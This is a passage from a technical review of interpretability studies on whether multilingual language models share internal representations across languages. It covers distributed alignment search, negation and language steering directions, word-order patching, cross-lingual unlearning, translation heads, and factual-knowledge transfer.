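Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training. Take "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". A model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Let b be its vector for the first sentence, the base, at some layer and position, and let s be the vector at the same place for the second, the source. In its one-dimensional form, DAS computes

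b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

where a is a direction of length 1 and s · a is the source's value along it. The formula gives b the source's value along a and keeps everything at right angles to a. The remaining layers then run on b′. Training adjusts a, but not the model, until the model continues "The man near the cabinet" with "are".

For example, suppose a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (3, 4). The base's value along a is 2 and the source's is 5, so the formula adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to b and gives (3.8, 3.4). Ordinary patching would replace b with all of s, giving (3, 4). In Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, DAS replaces one coordinate and keeps the other 2,047.

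To test another language, researchers keep the English direction and take b and s from a pair of French sentences. In the toy codes, the English step from "cat" to "dog" is (−1, 1, 0, 0). In the additive code, swapping along that direction turns cat_fr into exactly dog_fr. In the code with separate copies, both French words have value 0 along that direction, so the swap changes nothing.

### Three constructions in fifteen languages

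Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, applied this method to four models: mGPT, Tiny Aya, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. They preferred it to sparse autoencoders, which can find interpretable features even in untrained models and find different ones from one training run to the next. They tested three constructions:

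| Construction | Pair of openings | Expected continuation | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man / The men near the cabinet" | "is" / "are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | "he" / "she" | 13 |
| Object question | "I know that / what she saw" | "the" / full stop | 7 |

In the third construction, "what" already stands for the thing she saw, so the sentence can end. After "that", it still needs an object.

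The researchers trained a separate direction for each language, layer and position, and tested it on 100 new pairs. They measured how much the swap raised the probability of the source's continuation and lowered that of the base's. As one control, they measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give" after "The man near the cabinet". As another, they applied each direction to a different construction, for example an agreement direction to an object question.

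In all four models, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to either control, even between languages with different scripts. This is evidence against fully separate copies for each language.

The result is less clear evidence about grammar. A direction that separates "man" from "men" may represent how many people there are, and one that separates "James" from "Mary" may represent whether the person is a woman. Both are facts about meaning that a verb or pronoun reflects. Object questions test grammar more purely, but the researchers tested them in only seven languages, all Indo-European. The twelve languages they used to test number agreement are also all Indo-European. Only the pronoun test included Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

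### Word translations as an alternative explanation

The sentences match almost word for word across languages, so a direction might capture only that "is" corresponds to French "est" and "are" to "sont". Boguraev and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

They first changed the words whose probabilities they measured. A direction trained on "is" and "are" also worked for "has" and "have", both within a language and across languages, and it beat both controls. For object questions, they replaced "the" and the full stop with "a" and a comma. Transfer still beat the other-construction control, but at most positions it did not significantly beat the random-word control. They had no suitable alternative words for pronouns. The reply is therefore convincing for number agreement but less so for object questions, the construction that tests grammar most directly.

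Their second reply is that transfer is stronger between similar languages, whereas a direction that only translated words should work equally well for all languages. This is less convincing, because word meanings also align better between related languages, so a direction for word translation could easily show the same pattern. In the neuron comparison by Wilie and colleagues, for example, Danish and Swedish were one of the best-matched pairs.

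### Why transfer falls with typological distance

To measure how transfer varied with typological distance, the researchers computed distances from a database of syntactic features and fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between languages and between the four language models. Transfer was significantly weaker between more distant languages at all nine combinations of construction and position. Language family predicted transfer less consistently, since transfer within families was significantly better than transfer overall at only some positions, and never for object questions.

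Overlapping codes would produce such a gradient. Suppose each language has its own direction for the plural, and the English and French directions are at an angle θ. A French singular and plural differ by some distance d along the French direction. A swap along the English direction picks up d cos θ of this difference, and only a fraction cos θ of *that* change points along the French direction. The verb therefore receives

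d cos²θ

of the change it needs. That is all of it at 0°, half at 45° and nothing at 90°. If the angle widens with typological distance, transfer falls gradually.

A single shared direction could also produce the gradient. DAS can use anything that helps predict "is" and "are" in English, including parts of the vector that represent those particular words. The learned direction would then mix the shared plural with some English vocabulary, and the vocabulary would probably help more in Dutch than in Farsi. Languages also divide grammatical categories differently. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two things as well as a plural, so an English number direction might not fit it.

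The surface account explains some of the gradient too. Typologically close languages also tend to share more tokens and cognates, and the researchers had too little data to separate these factors. But transfer between scripts suggests that shared tokens are not the only cause. The results fit both overlapping codes and one shared code with language-specific additions, and this experiment can't easily distinguish the two.

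A strict pivot, in which everything runs through the dominant training language, fits the evidence less well. In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from other languages. How strongly a language acted as a hub in this way correlated with its similarity to the other languages (0.59 to 0.85, depending on the construction). The correlation with its amount of training text was 0.72 for pronouns but only 0.23 and 0.20 for the other two constructions. Training text should have mattered more if the pivot were strict. These correlations are very uncertain, though, because there were only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

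### Grammatical features

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already found features for number, gender and tense that are shared across languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B. They trained one classifier for each combination of concept and language, using the middle layer's vectors for text in 23 languages. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and picked the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

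The sets of features for the same concept overlapped by up to 50% between languages. Under the Haiku study's overlap formula, 50% means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, so most of the overlap wasn't due to features that matter for every concept.

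The researchers then removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, and the Llama classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64%. But they had selected the features because they influenced the classifiers, so removing them was bound to reduce accuracy. The result shows what the classifiers depend on, but the model itself may use something else.

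A translation test addresses this better. The researchers raised or lowered the shared features while the models translated, and report that they could selectively change properties such as number or tense. Another concern is that they trained the dictionary on mostly English text, so it could lack features for grammar that English doesn't have, which would exaggerate the amount of sharing.

### Adding and removing "not"

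Negation is a harder test for a surface explanation because languages express it so differently. English puts "not" before the verb, French wraps the verb in "ne … pas", and Vietnamese uses "không". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied it in six models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They didn't train a direction as DAS does. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation and averaged the difference between their vectors:

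d = (1/150) Σ (h_negative − h_positive)

While a model translated a sentence, they added a multiple of d to the model's vectors to insert a negation, or subtracted a multiple of d to remove one. They counted the negation as flipped only if the translation was also in the requested language and kept the rest of the content.

The English direction worked well in the other languages. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B and in Qwen3.5 9B, it inserted a negation into 93–100% of French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences and removed one from 88–99%. Across all six models, its lowest rates were 48% for insertion and 77% for removal. The rates for random directions were typically 0%. In the three models that the researchers tested further, the English direction inserted or removed negation in at least 85% of Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences.

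The direction controlled more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" instead of using "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

The negation directions for the four languages had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another, or angles of about 35° to 61°. They were far closer than unrelated directions would be, but not identical. This resembles the overlapping codes described above, although directions estimated from only 150 pairs would differ somewhat even if the true ones were the same.

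In three of the models, changing a single sparse feature was enough to flip sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, changing one feature that fires mostly on negation words flipped at least 91% of sentences in each of the four main languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found little sharing for negation, but they compared the 32 most influential features at one layer, while Nguyen and colleagues searched several layers for a feature that worked. Both results could hold, because a model can have one shared negation feature among many that are not shared.

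These results don't rule out an English pivot, because a model that converted every source sentence into English internally would also respond to one negation direction. In the main experiments, the models translated every non-English sentence into English. The researchers report similar results for other target languages, but an English pivot could explain those too. Other researchers have reported that a direction related to refusing requests also works across languages.

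### Word order

Translation also requires putting words in the right order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether word order is separate from the choice of language, using activation patching in mGPT, Aya Expanse 8B and Llama 3 8B. One prompt asks for the French for "green car", which begins with the noun, "voiture". The other asks for the Dutch for "red chair", which begins with the adjective, "rode". The researchers patched vectors from the Dutch prompt into the French one, a layer at a time. In Llama, the most likely next word changed as follows:

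| Layer from which the change appears | Next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" (French, car) | Nothing |
| 14 | "verte" (French, green) | Word order |
| 17 | "groene" (Dutch, green) | Word order and language |
| 19 | "rode" (Dutch, red) | Everything |

The new finding is the "verte" stage, where the model still writes French but starts with the adjective, as Dutch does. Averaged over languages, word order changed before language in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. But the effect on word order alone was small, raising the probability of the expected word by at most 0.10, and by at most 0.02 in mGPT. Adjectives also come first in English, so a general pull towards English could produce the same result in this example.

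In the same study, logit lens results showed that when Llama translated a German phrase for "red apple" into French, its middle layers favoured the English "apple" over "red" at the point where French needs the noun. The intermediate words were English, but they followed French order. This is evidence against the model composing a whole English phrase and then translating it, though it could still pivot through single English words.

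In Llama and Aya, one attention head per model had most of the effect on word order. Replacing its output with its average output for another target language shifted predictions more when that language used a different word order. But the head's average outputs were no more similar for languages with the same order than for languages with different orders. The same component can therefore perform the same function in several languages using different vectors.

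*Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that translation is a series of steps instead of "a single-step transfer through an abstract interlingua". This rejects a rather demanding kind of interlingua, because even classical interlingual systems needed a generator to turn the common representation into ordered words. A neural network may well spread that work over several layers.

### Directions that set the output language

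The opposite experiment tries to change the language and keep the content. Early studies looked for individual neurons that are active mainly in one language (Tang et al., 2024; Kojima et al., 2024), and later work describes the neurons that influence language choice as concentrated in particular layers. But a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so switching it off would affect more than Korean. More recent studies therefore change directions in the model's activation space instead of single neurons.

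Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for such directions in Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He collected vectors for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and computed the directions along which they varied most. At each layer, he chose the one that best separated the two languages and called it the language axis, v. Steering moves a vector h along it:

h′ = h + α Δ v

Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, so α = 1 moves a vector by that distance. He compared this with shifts of the same length in random directions.

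In Qwen, steering at layer 18 of 24 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the characters in responses to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. Steering the opposite way cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random direction. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share a script, so the axis doesn't just represent script. The control was less clean in Llama's late layers, where random directions also shifted the language somewhat.

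Srivastav also removed the axis by setting each vector's value along it to the average. At Qwen's last layer, this cut the Chinese share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. Llama also defaulted to English, as Gemma 3 did in *Translation Heads*. But removing the axis in Qwen's early and middle layers made no difference, so information about the language must also be available elsewhere, perhaps in other directions or at other positions. Removing the axis also didn't fully suppress Spanish.

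It is less certain that steering preserves the content. Srivastav measured the language and repetitiveness of the output but offers only sample answers as evidence that the meaning stays the same. In one sample, the prompt is a Chinese news item about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize. The normal Chinese answer confirms that he won, while the steered English answer denies that the committee announced it. Steering may have changed the model's answer as well as its language, though the difference in a single sample could also arise because a small model is unreliable.

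### Erasing a fact in one language or in all of them

Unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular facts, allow a similar test on a model's weights. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Lizzo and Heck translated it into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added versions of the Hindi and Chinese text in Latin letters. They tested Aya-23 and several generations of the Llama and Mistral families.

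They used two measures. Model utility combines nine measures of general ability, usually relative to the unchanged model. Forget quality is a p-value from a comparison of outputs, and a value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting. Lizzo and Heck describe the comparison as one with the original model, but this can't be right, because an original model compared with itself would score 1, and their original models score around 10⁻¹⁵ or lower in most cases. The figures make sense if the comparison is with a model that never learned the facts, as is usual with this benchmark.

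Most methods did not make the multilingual models forget facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The exception was UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the weights that are most important for the facts to be forgotten and removes them. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 successfully forgot in Spanish (with a score of 0.197) and Italian (0.249). It failed to forget in Hindi (0.04), but scored 0.174 when the same Hindi was written in Latin letters. Aya showed the same difference between scripts for Hindi and Chinese. Script therefore affects how far forgetting spreads, as the surface account would predict.

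The most relevant experiment splits the directions that UNLEARN finds into a part common to all the languages and, for each language, a residual at right angles to that part. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language, with little loss of general ability. Removing one language's residual made it forget them mainly in that language.

The first result fits a shared store of facts. The second could be explained in two ways. The residual might contain a separate copy of the fact for that language, or it might contain the connections through which questions in that language reach the shared store. Removing either would stop the model from recalling the fact in that language only.

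Lizzo and Heck don't describe a control in which they removed an equally large random part of the weights, and they don't say which model they used for this experiment. The models learned about the invented authors through additional training, so they may not store those facts the same way they store facts from pretraining.

### A double dissociation

Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one kind of brain damage impairs speech but not comprehension and another does the reverse. Either case alone could mean only that one ability is more fragile. Together, they suggest that speech and comprehension depend on different things.

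Two tests of whether a language model shares one code are whether one intervention can change the content in every language without changing the output language, and whether another can change the language without changing the content. The additive toy code passes both tests, while separate copies for each language fail them. In the additive code, adding (−1, 1, 0, 0) turns "cat" into "dog" in both languages, and adding (0, 0, −3, 3) turns English into French for both animals.

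A double dissociation would support a weak interlingua over a strong one, because a strong interlingua would have no language direction in its middle layers for the second intervention to change. But a model that pivots through English and represents the output language separately would produce the same result, so the double dissociation can't show whether the shared concept is neutral or English.

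The negation study provides good evidence for the first half, because a flip counted only if the output language stayed the same. The evidence for the second half, from the language axis, is weaker because nobody systematically checked the content. The two studies also used different models. Nguyen and colleagues searched for their directions between 10% and 55% of the way through each model, whereas steering from English to Chinese in Qwen worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24. To exclude a strong interlingua in the middle layers, both interventions would have to work at the same layers of the same model. (The unlearning experiment doesn't fill the gap, since it separates forgetting in one language from forgetting in all of them, not content from the choice of language.)

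Lindsey and colleagues came closest to this within one model. Their swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed either the content or the language of the answer without changing the other. But they tested a single prompt, and they changed the language features in earlier layers than the antonym features.

### Steering through an unused route

One objection to all of these experiments is that changing a direction can affect the output even if the model never uses that direction in ordinary processing. The objection applies especially to DAS, because its training selects whatever direction produces the desired output.

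Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it became negative, the later layers would make the model write "are". Neither number explains how the model normally chooses its verbs. Now suppose DAS learns the diagonal direction a = (0.71, 0.71). If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0), the formula produces (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model writes "are". DAS has copied information from a number that has no effect into one that normally never changes, which makes it look as though DAS has found the direction the model uses to choose plural verbs.

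Controls with random words or other constructions wouldn't expose this, because the false direction is specific to "is" and "are". Testing it on new sentences wouldn't expose it either. Transfer to another language is a stricter test, because the later layers have to respond to the same change when the model processes French. But successful transfer would only show that the two languages share the response, not that the model normally relies on it.

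Directions computed from averages answer this objection better. In the example, the average difference between plural and singular is (−2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (−1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the model still writes "is". An average difference is always 0 for a number that never varies, so the negation results are much less open to the objection than the DAS results. They are still somewhat open to it because Nguyen and colleagues added two to six times the average difference, and at that strength small errors in the direction could matter.

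Another test is to remove a direction by fixing every vector's value along it at the average. If French verbs agree with their subjects through the direction learned from English, removing it should make French agreement fail. If agreement still works, the model doesn't need that direction. But a failure doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal direction turns the singular (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), so the model wrongly writes "are", although it never normally uses that direction. Removing the direction of the average difference only sets the first number to 0, which doesn't harm agreement. Boguraev and colleagues swapped values along their directions but did not report removing them, so their results show that the directions *can* control agreement in other languages but not whether the models need them.

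## Translation and factual recall as behavioural tests

A model that translates through a common code only has to convert the source language into the code and the code into the target language. Its French-to-Turkish score should then depend on how well it reads French and how well it writes Turkish, and on nothing specific to that pair. If the model also stores facts in the common code, it should be able to answer a Turkish question with a fact it learned from English text. Researchers can test both predictions largely from the model's answers.

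### Predicting translation from one language at a time

Brinton and colleagues tested the first prediction on Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B, using translations between 24 languages. They measured each model's competence l in each language without any translation, and fitted

BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β_S l_S + β_T l_T

where S is the source language and T the target. A second version added the product l_S × l_T with its own coefficient. They argued that if the models used separate mechanisms for particular language pairs, the product should improve the predictions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in BLEU that each version explains, for the 18 languages covered by every measure:

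| Measure of competence | Llama | Llama, with product | Aya | Aya, with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Preferring grammatical sentences | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (GlobalMMLU) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

The product added almost nothing. Brinton and colleagues also dropped the competence measures and gave each language one number as a source and another as a target. The sum of the source language's source number and the target language's target number explained 93.2% of the variation for Llama and 87.9% for Aya.

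The product is a poor test, though, because it doesn't represent anything particular to a language pair. Suppose a model is equally competent in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Ukrainian, but has learned shortcuts between close relatives:

| | Into Portuguese | Into Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| From Spanish | 30 | 20 |
| From Russian | 20 | 30 |

All four products are the same, so the equation predicts 25 everywhere, with or without the product, even though every difference in the table comes from the pairing.

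The fit with one number for each source language and one for each target language is a fairer test. It would explain none of the variation in this example, because every row and column averages 25. In the real data, any pair-specific effects must be part of the unexplained 7% for Llama and 12% for Aya, which also includes noise, so they are small compared with the differences between languages.

But most of those differences come from the target language. Average scores varied 9.3 times as much across targets as across sources in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya, which puts the source language's share of the variation at about 9% in Llama and 18% in Aya. The unexplained share is about three quarters as large as the source language's share in Llama and two thirds as large in Aya, so effects specific to a language pair could matter nearly as much as the choice of source language. Brinton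 and colleagues acknowledge that the large target effect may also come partly from BLEU. It counts exact matches, so it tends to penalise target languages with many word endings, regardless of how the model translates.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the model uses an interlingua. If a model translated everything through English, its scores would depend on how well it translates each source language into English and English into each target language. Separate translators for every language pair could produce a similar pattern if their quality depended on how much text the model had seen in the two languages.

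### Attention heads in 56 directions

To look for the mechanism, Brinton and colleagues searched for attention heads that translation depends on. They used eight languages, which make 56 ordered pairs. For each pair, they took a correct translation r and compared how probable the model found it after the right source sentence and after a wrong one:

M = log P(r | right source) − log P(r | wrong source)

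Patching every head separately would take too many runs, so they estimated each head's effect from the gradient of M:

effect ≈ ∇M · (head's output with right source − its output with wrong source)

The strongest heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and 15 to 20 of Aya. Nine of Llama's top ten heads ranked among the 30 most influential in all 56 directions, and the tenth did so in 55. Their effects nearly always had the same sign and were much smaller when the model only had to repeat a sentence in the same language.

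Brinton and colleagues then ablated the ten heads that pushed the output most strongly towards correct translations in each target language, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. BLEU fell by roughly twice as much as when they ablated random heads from the same layers. On GlobalMMLU questions, ablating the selected heads also lowered the right answer's score relative to a wrong one's by more than ablating random heads did. They conclude that translation reuses components involved in other tasks.

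The grammar results are weaker. Ablating the heads lowered Llama's average preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092 (from 8.64), compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya, ablating random heads lowered it more (0.045 compared with 0.026). Brinton and colleagues accept that the effect is no larger than the control, but point out that the preference fell in all eight languages. However, ablating random heads also lowered it in seven of the eight in each model. The result was clearer for heads that work *against* correct translations. Ablating them raised the grammar preference in all eight languages, by an average of 0.179 in Llama, while the random control barely changed it. Ablating heads that make a model less confident in general could also have this effect.

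The question-answering test may also be flawed. The averages came from translation prompts, so if the researchers inserted them into GlobalMMLU questions, they may have added a misleading translation signal as well as removing the heads' normal output.

Even if the heads do work in both tasks, this finding has the same limit as Feucht and colleagues' results. Heads shared by all 56 translation directions are evidence against an independent circuit for each language pair, but those heads could still carry a separate copy of each concept for each language.

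### Improving Xhosa without translations

The third test was to train a model further on a language it handles badly. If translation goes through a common code, training on text in that language alone should improve translation, because the model can already turn the code into English. Brinton and colleagues chose Xhosa and trained Llama 3.1 8B and TinyAya 3B on 100 million tokens each. One version of the training text was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no sentences paired with translations. The other paired Xhosa sentences with English translations.

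| Further training | Llama, Xhosa to English | TinyAya, Xhosa to English | Llama, English to Xhosa | TinyAya, English to Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.84 | 23.46 | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| Unaligned text | 24.81 | 26.64 | 2.49 | 4.00 |
| Sentence pairs | 24.88 | 27.80 | 4.25 | 3.79 |

In translation into English, Llama's BLEU gain from unaligned text was 99% of its gain from sentence pairs, and TinyAya's was 73%. In translation into Xhosa, Llama's figure was only 38%, but all the scores in that direction are so low that the differences mean little.

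The result shows that a trained model can get much better at translating from a language without seeing more translations. It is weaker evidence of how the connection between Xhosa and English arose. Llama already scored 16.84 before the experiment, so it had some connection, which it may have learned from parallel text on the web. Brinton and colleagues allow that such text may be necessary in pretraining. If the model had separate copies for each language and existing links between them, better reading of Xhosa would also improve the translations.

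Two details make the 99% less impressive. First, only the unaligned training included French and German text to prevent forgetting. Training on sentence pairs lowered Llama's French-to-English score from 43.27 to 38.87, while unaligned training lowered it only to 42.28. If the sentence pairs also damaged Llama's general ability to translate into English, its Xhosa score after that training understates how much it can learn from parallel text. Second, training Llama on unaligned German text instead raised its Xhosa-to-English score to 19.13, a gain more than a quarter as large as the one from Xhosa text. Thai text had no such effect, but some of the improvement from Xhosa text may still have little to do with knowing Xhosa.

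Brinton and colleagues claim that an interlingua accounts for a large proportion of language models' translation performance. They think other mechanisms probably exist alongside it, and cite earlier evidence of components specialised for translating words. Their results are stronger evidence against separate translators for each language pair than against a pivot through English.

### The same answer from different copies

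Factual recall looks like a stricter test than translation, because the question doesn't contain the answer. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Bach, city of birth, Eisenach). If a model gives Eisenach as Bach's birthplace in both English and Japanese, it may have stored the fact once in a common code, or it may have learned it separately in each language.

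A model could plausibly learn the same fact separately in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall a fact in a given language more reliably the more often it occurs in the pretraining text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Well-known facts occur often in many languages, so a model could answer consistently across languages without sharing knowledge between them.

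Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested whether languages share stored facts by editing models with 7 billion parameters, using 13 languages in seven scripts. They changed a model's weights so that it gave a false answer to a question in one language, then asked the same question in the others. If the languages share one stored fact, the false answer should appear in all of them.

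The answers agreed across languages more often than the edits carried over. In BLOOM, for pairs of languages with different scripts, a fact answered correctly in one language was also answered correctly in the other 36% of the time on average, while an edit made in one language carried over to the other only 8.4% of the time. In Mistral, the figures for languages that share a script were 54.7% and 37.6%. Languages written in Cyrillic shared more edits with one another than with Latin-script languages, even though their answers agreed less with one another.

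This is good evidence that agreement alone doesn't establish a common store. The low figures are weaker evidence that the store is separate. An edit trains the model to produce a particular string, and a false birthplace such as "Leipzig" is the same string in English, French and Spanish but not in Russian or Japanese. Edits could therefore spread within a script because the *answer* looks the same. The test also counts only the new false answer. If an edit in English destroyed the Japanese answer without replacing it with the false one, the languages would clearly share something, but the score would be zero. (Some facts did cross scripts. In BLOOM, 28% of edits made in Italian appeared in Hindi.)

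### Where the language enters

The editing results don't show at which step sharing breaks down. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, divided recall into steps by patching the last vector of an English prompt into a prompt in another language, one layer at a time. In two decoders, XGLM and EuroLLM, information reached that position in this order:

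1. **Relation.** A vector from "France's capital is" goes into a Spanish prompt that asks for France's official language. The model answers "París", in Spanish. It has taken "capital of" from the English prompt but not the output language.
2. **Language.** At somewhat later layers, the same vector goes into a Spanish prompt that asks for the capital of Germany. The answer is "Berlin", in English. The vector now carries the language as well, but the subject still comes from the Spanish prompt.
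3. **Object.** Later still, the vector already contains "Paris", and the Spanish prompt no longer affects the answer.

Dumas and colleagues found in their translation experiments that the output language comes before the concept. This is compatible with the order that Fierro and colleagues report, although they present it as different. In both studies, the language comes before the content of the answer. Every translation prompt has the same task, so the translation experiments have no change of relation to detect.

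The first two steps are evidence that subjects and relations are largely interchangeable between languages. A relation read in English works on a subject read in Spanish, and the model can still answer in either language. Retrieving the object seems to depend more on the language. In the decoder-only models, retrieval relied mainly on attention layers in English and on feed-forward layers in most other languages. In mT5, an encoder-decoder model, the relation and language arrived at about the same layers, so the experiment couldn't separate them.

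These results describe successful recall, because the researchers used only facts that the models got right. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 facts in English and 308 in Korean. The mechanism could be fully shared for those 308 and still be missing for the rest. All the patches came from English prompts, so the results would also fit a model that retrieved every fact through English.

### Facts that stay in one language

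Most facts in real training text appear in several languages, which makes it hard to know which language a model learned them from. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) selected facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages and asked about them in the other 11. Eight models struggled, even on facts they could recall in the original language.

A model can translate well and still answer knowledge questions less accurately when they mix languages. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 translated into English about as well as Google Translate, yet its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell from 81.8% to 68.6% when the question and options were in a mixture of languages. Part of the drop comes from the format, because models tended to avoid an option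 if it was the only one not in English. They scored worst when that option was the right answer, and better than on the all-English test when it was a wrong one.

Two studies from September 2026 controlled what the models could learn in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts. They then tested the model on those facts in Persian, giving it five possible answers chosen to be hard to tell apart. When a question asked where an Iranian had died, for example, the wrong answers were other Iranian cities.

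When the model answered a question correctly in English, it was also right in Persian 39.9% of the time, compared with 24.4% when its English answer was wrong. Before the Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so easier questions don't fully explain the gap. If 24.4% is the success rate for guessing, about a fifth of the facts transferred, or somewhat more, since some of the correct English answers must also have been guesses. Transfer was close to the guessing level for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English text. For those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model was right 46% to 51% of the time.

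Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining text of bilingual models, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact occurred 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact occurred in languages A and B. Their score is 100 × β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. If a hundred Arabic mentions raise accuracy in Arabic by 20 points and a hundred English ones raise it by 1 point, an English mention is worth 5% of an Arabic one.

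| Languages | Parameters | Value of a mention in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and its clone | 360 million | −2.6% |
| English and its clone | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Clone with identical starting embeddings | 360 million | 78.6% |
| Clone with half of each embedding shared | 360 million | 82.7% |
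| English and Arabic, with each Arabic word replaced by an English one | 360 million | 12.6% |
| The same with a shuffled dictionary | 360 million | 3.0% |

Gaber and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise. The clone result is striking because a clone differs from English only in its token IDs. The model gave the English and clone embeddings a similar structure but did not match each English token with its counterpart in the clone. This is close to the separate-subspace account, but without the links between subspaces.

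The last two rows are evidence that shared tokens are not enough without shared meanings. Replacing each Arabic word with its English translation helped a good deal, but replacing words using a random dictionary helped little. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters didn't help, with a score of −0.3%.

Learning two languages evidently isn't enough to give a model a common code. Large chat models could still have one, because their training differs from the training in these experiments. Gaber and colleagues gave both languages equal shares of the text and kept parallel documents out, whereas chat models usually have a dominant language, some parallel text and much longer training. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments with cloned English, equal shares also left the embeddings unaligned, and a dominant language improved the alignment.

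### Failures of reading, storage and output

Suppose a model has learned from English text that Cultramive sells bicycles, but can't answer when asked in Arabic what Cultramive sells. The failure could arise at any of three points.

The model may not recognise the name Cultramive in Arabic, because nothing in its training connects the Arabic spelling with the English one. This could happen even if the model uses the same internal code in both languages for "company", and likewise for "bicycle". The Persian experiment has the same problem, because deleting every sentence about a person leaves the model no chance to learn the name's Persian spelling. Oji and colleagues tried to fix this by putting the names back in neutral sentences, and accuracy fell further. But neutral sentences don't show whom the names refer to. Gaber and colleagues repeated their main experiments with common personal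 names, which should be easier to recognise.

The fact may be stored in a form that only English input can retrieve, even if the concepts are shared. In the additive toy code, English "cat" is (1, 0, 3, 0), English "dog" is (0, 1, 3, 0) and French "cat" is (1, 0, 0, 3). Suppose the model stores a fact about cats in a unit that multiplies its input by (1, 0, 3, 0), adds up the result and responds if the total is above 9.5. English "cat" gives 10, English "dog" gives 9 and French "cat" gives 1. The unit relies on the English marker, so the French question doesn't retrieve the fact. A unit that multiplied by (1, 0, 0, 0) would respond equally to "cat" in both languages. This kind of storage failure counts against the interlingua account's claim that later computation uses the common code.

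Finally, the model may retrieve the answer but fail to write it in the required language. *PolyFact* (2026) tracked the correct answer's rank across layers and found cases where the English form ranked high in later layers while the form in the required language stayed low. Further training that rewarded consistent answers across languages reduced the problem. These rankings fit the proposal in *Paths Not Taken* (2025) that a model recalls the fact in a largely English form and converts it in its late layers. They also fit a language-neutral code, since a neutral concept can look English when decoded into words.

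Ordinary questions can therefore underestimate what a model has stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) used prompts that drew on other languages to recover facts that models had missed. This worked even for facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question. But such prompts would also help if the model stored a separate copy of each fact for each language, because a model that can't find the Turkish copy could find the English one. To show that storage causes the failure, researchers would have to check that the model recognises the subject in Turkish and can write the answer in Turkish, but still can't connect the two.

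## An experiment that could separate the accounts

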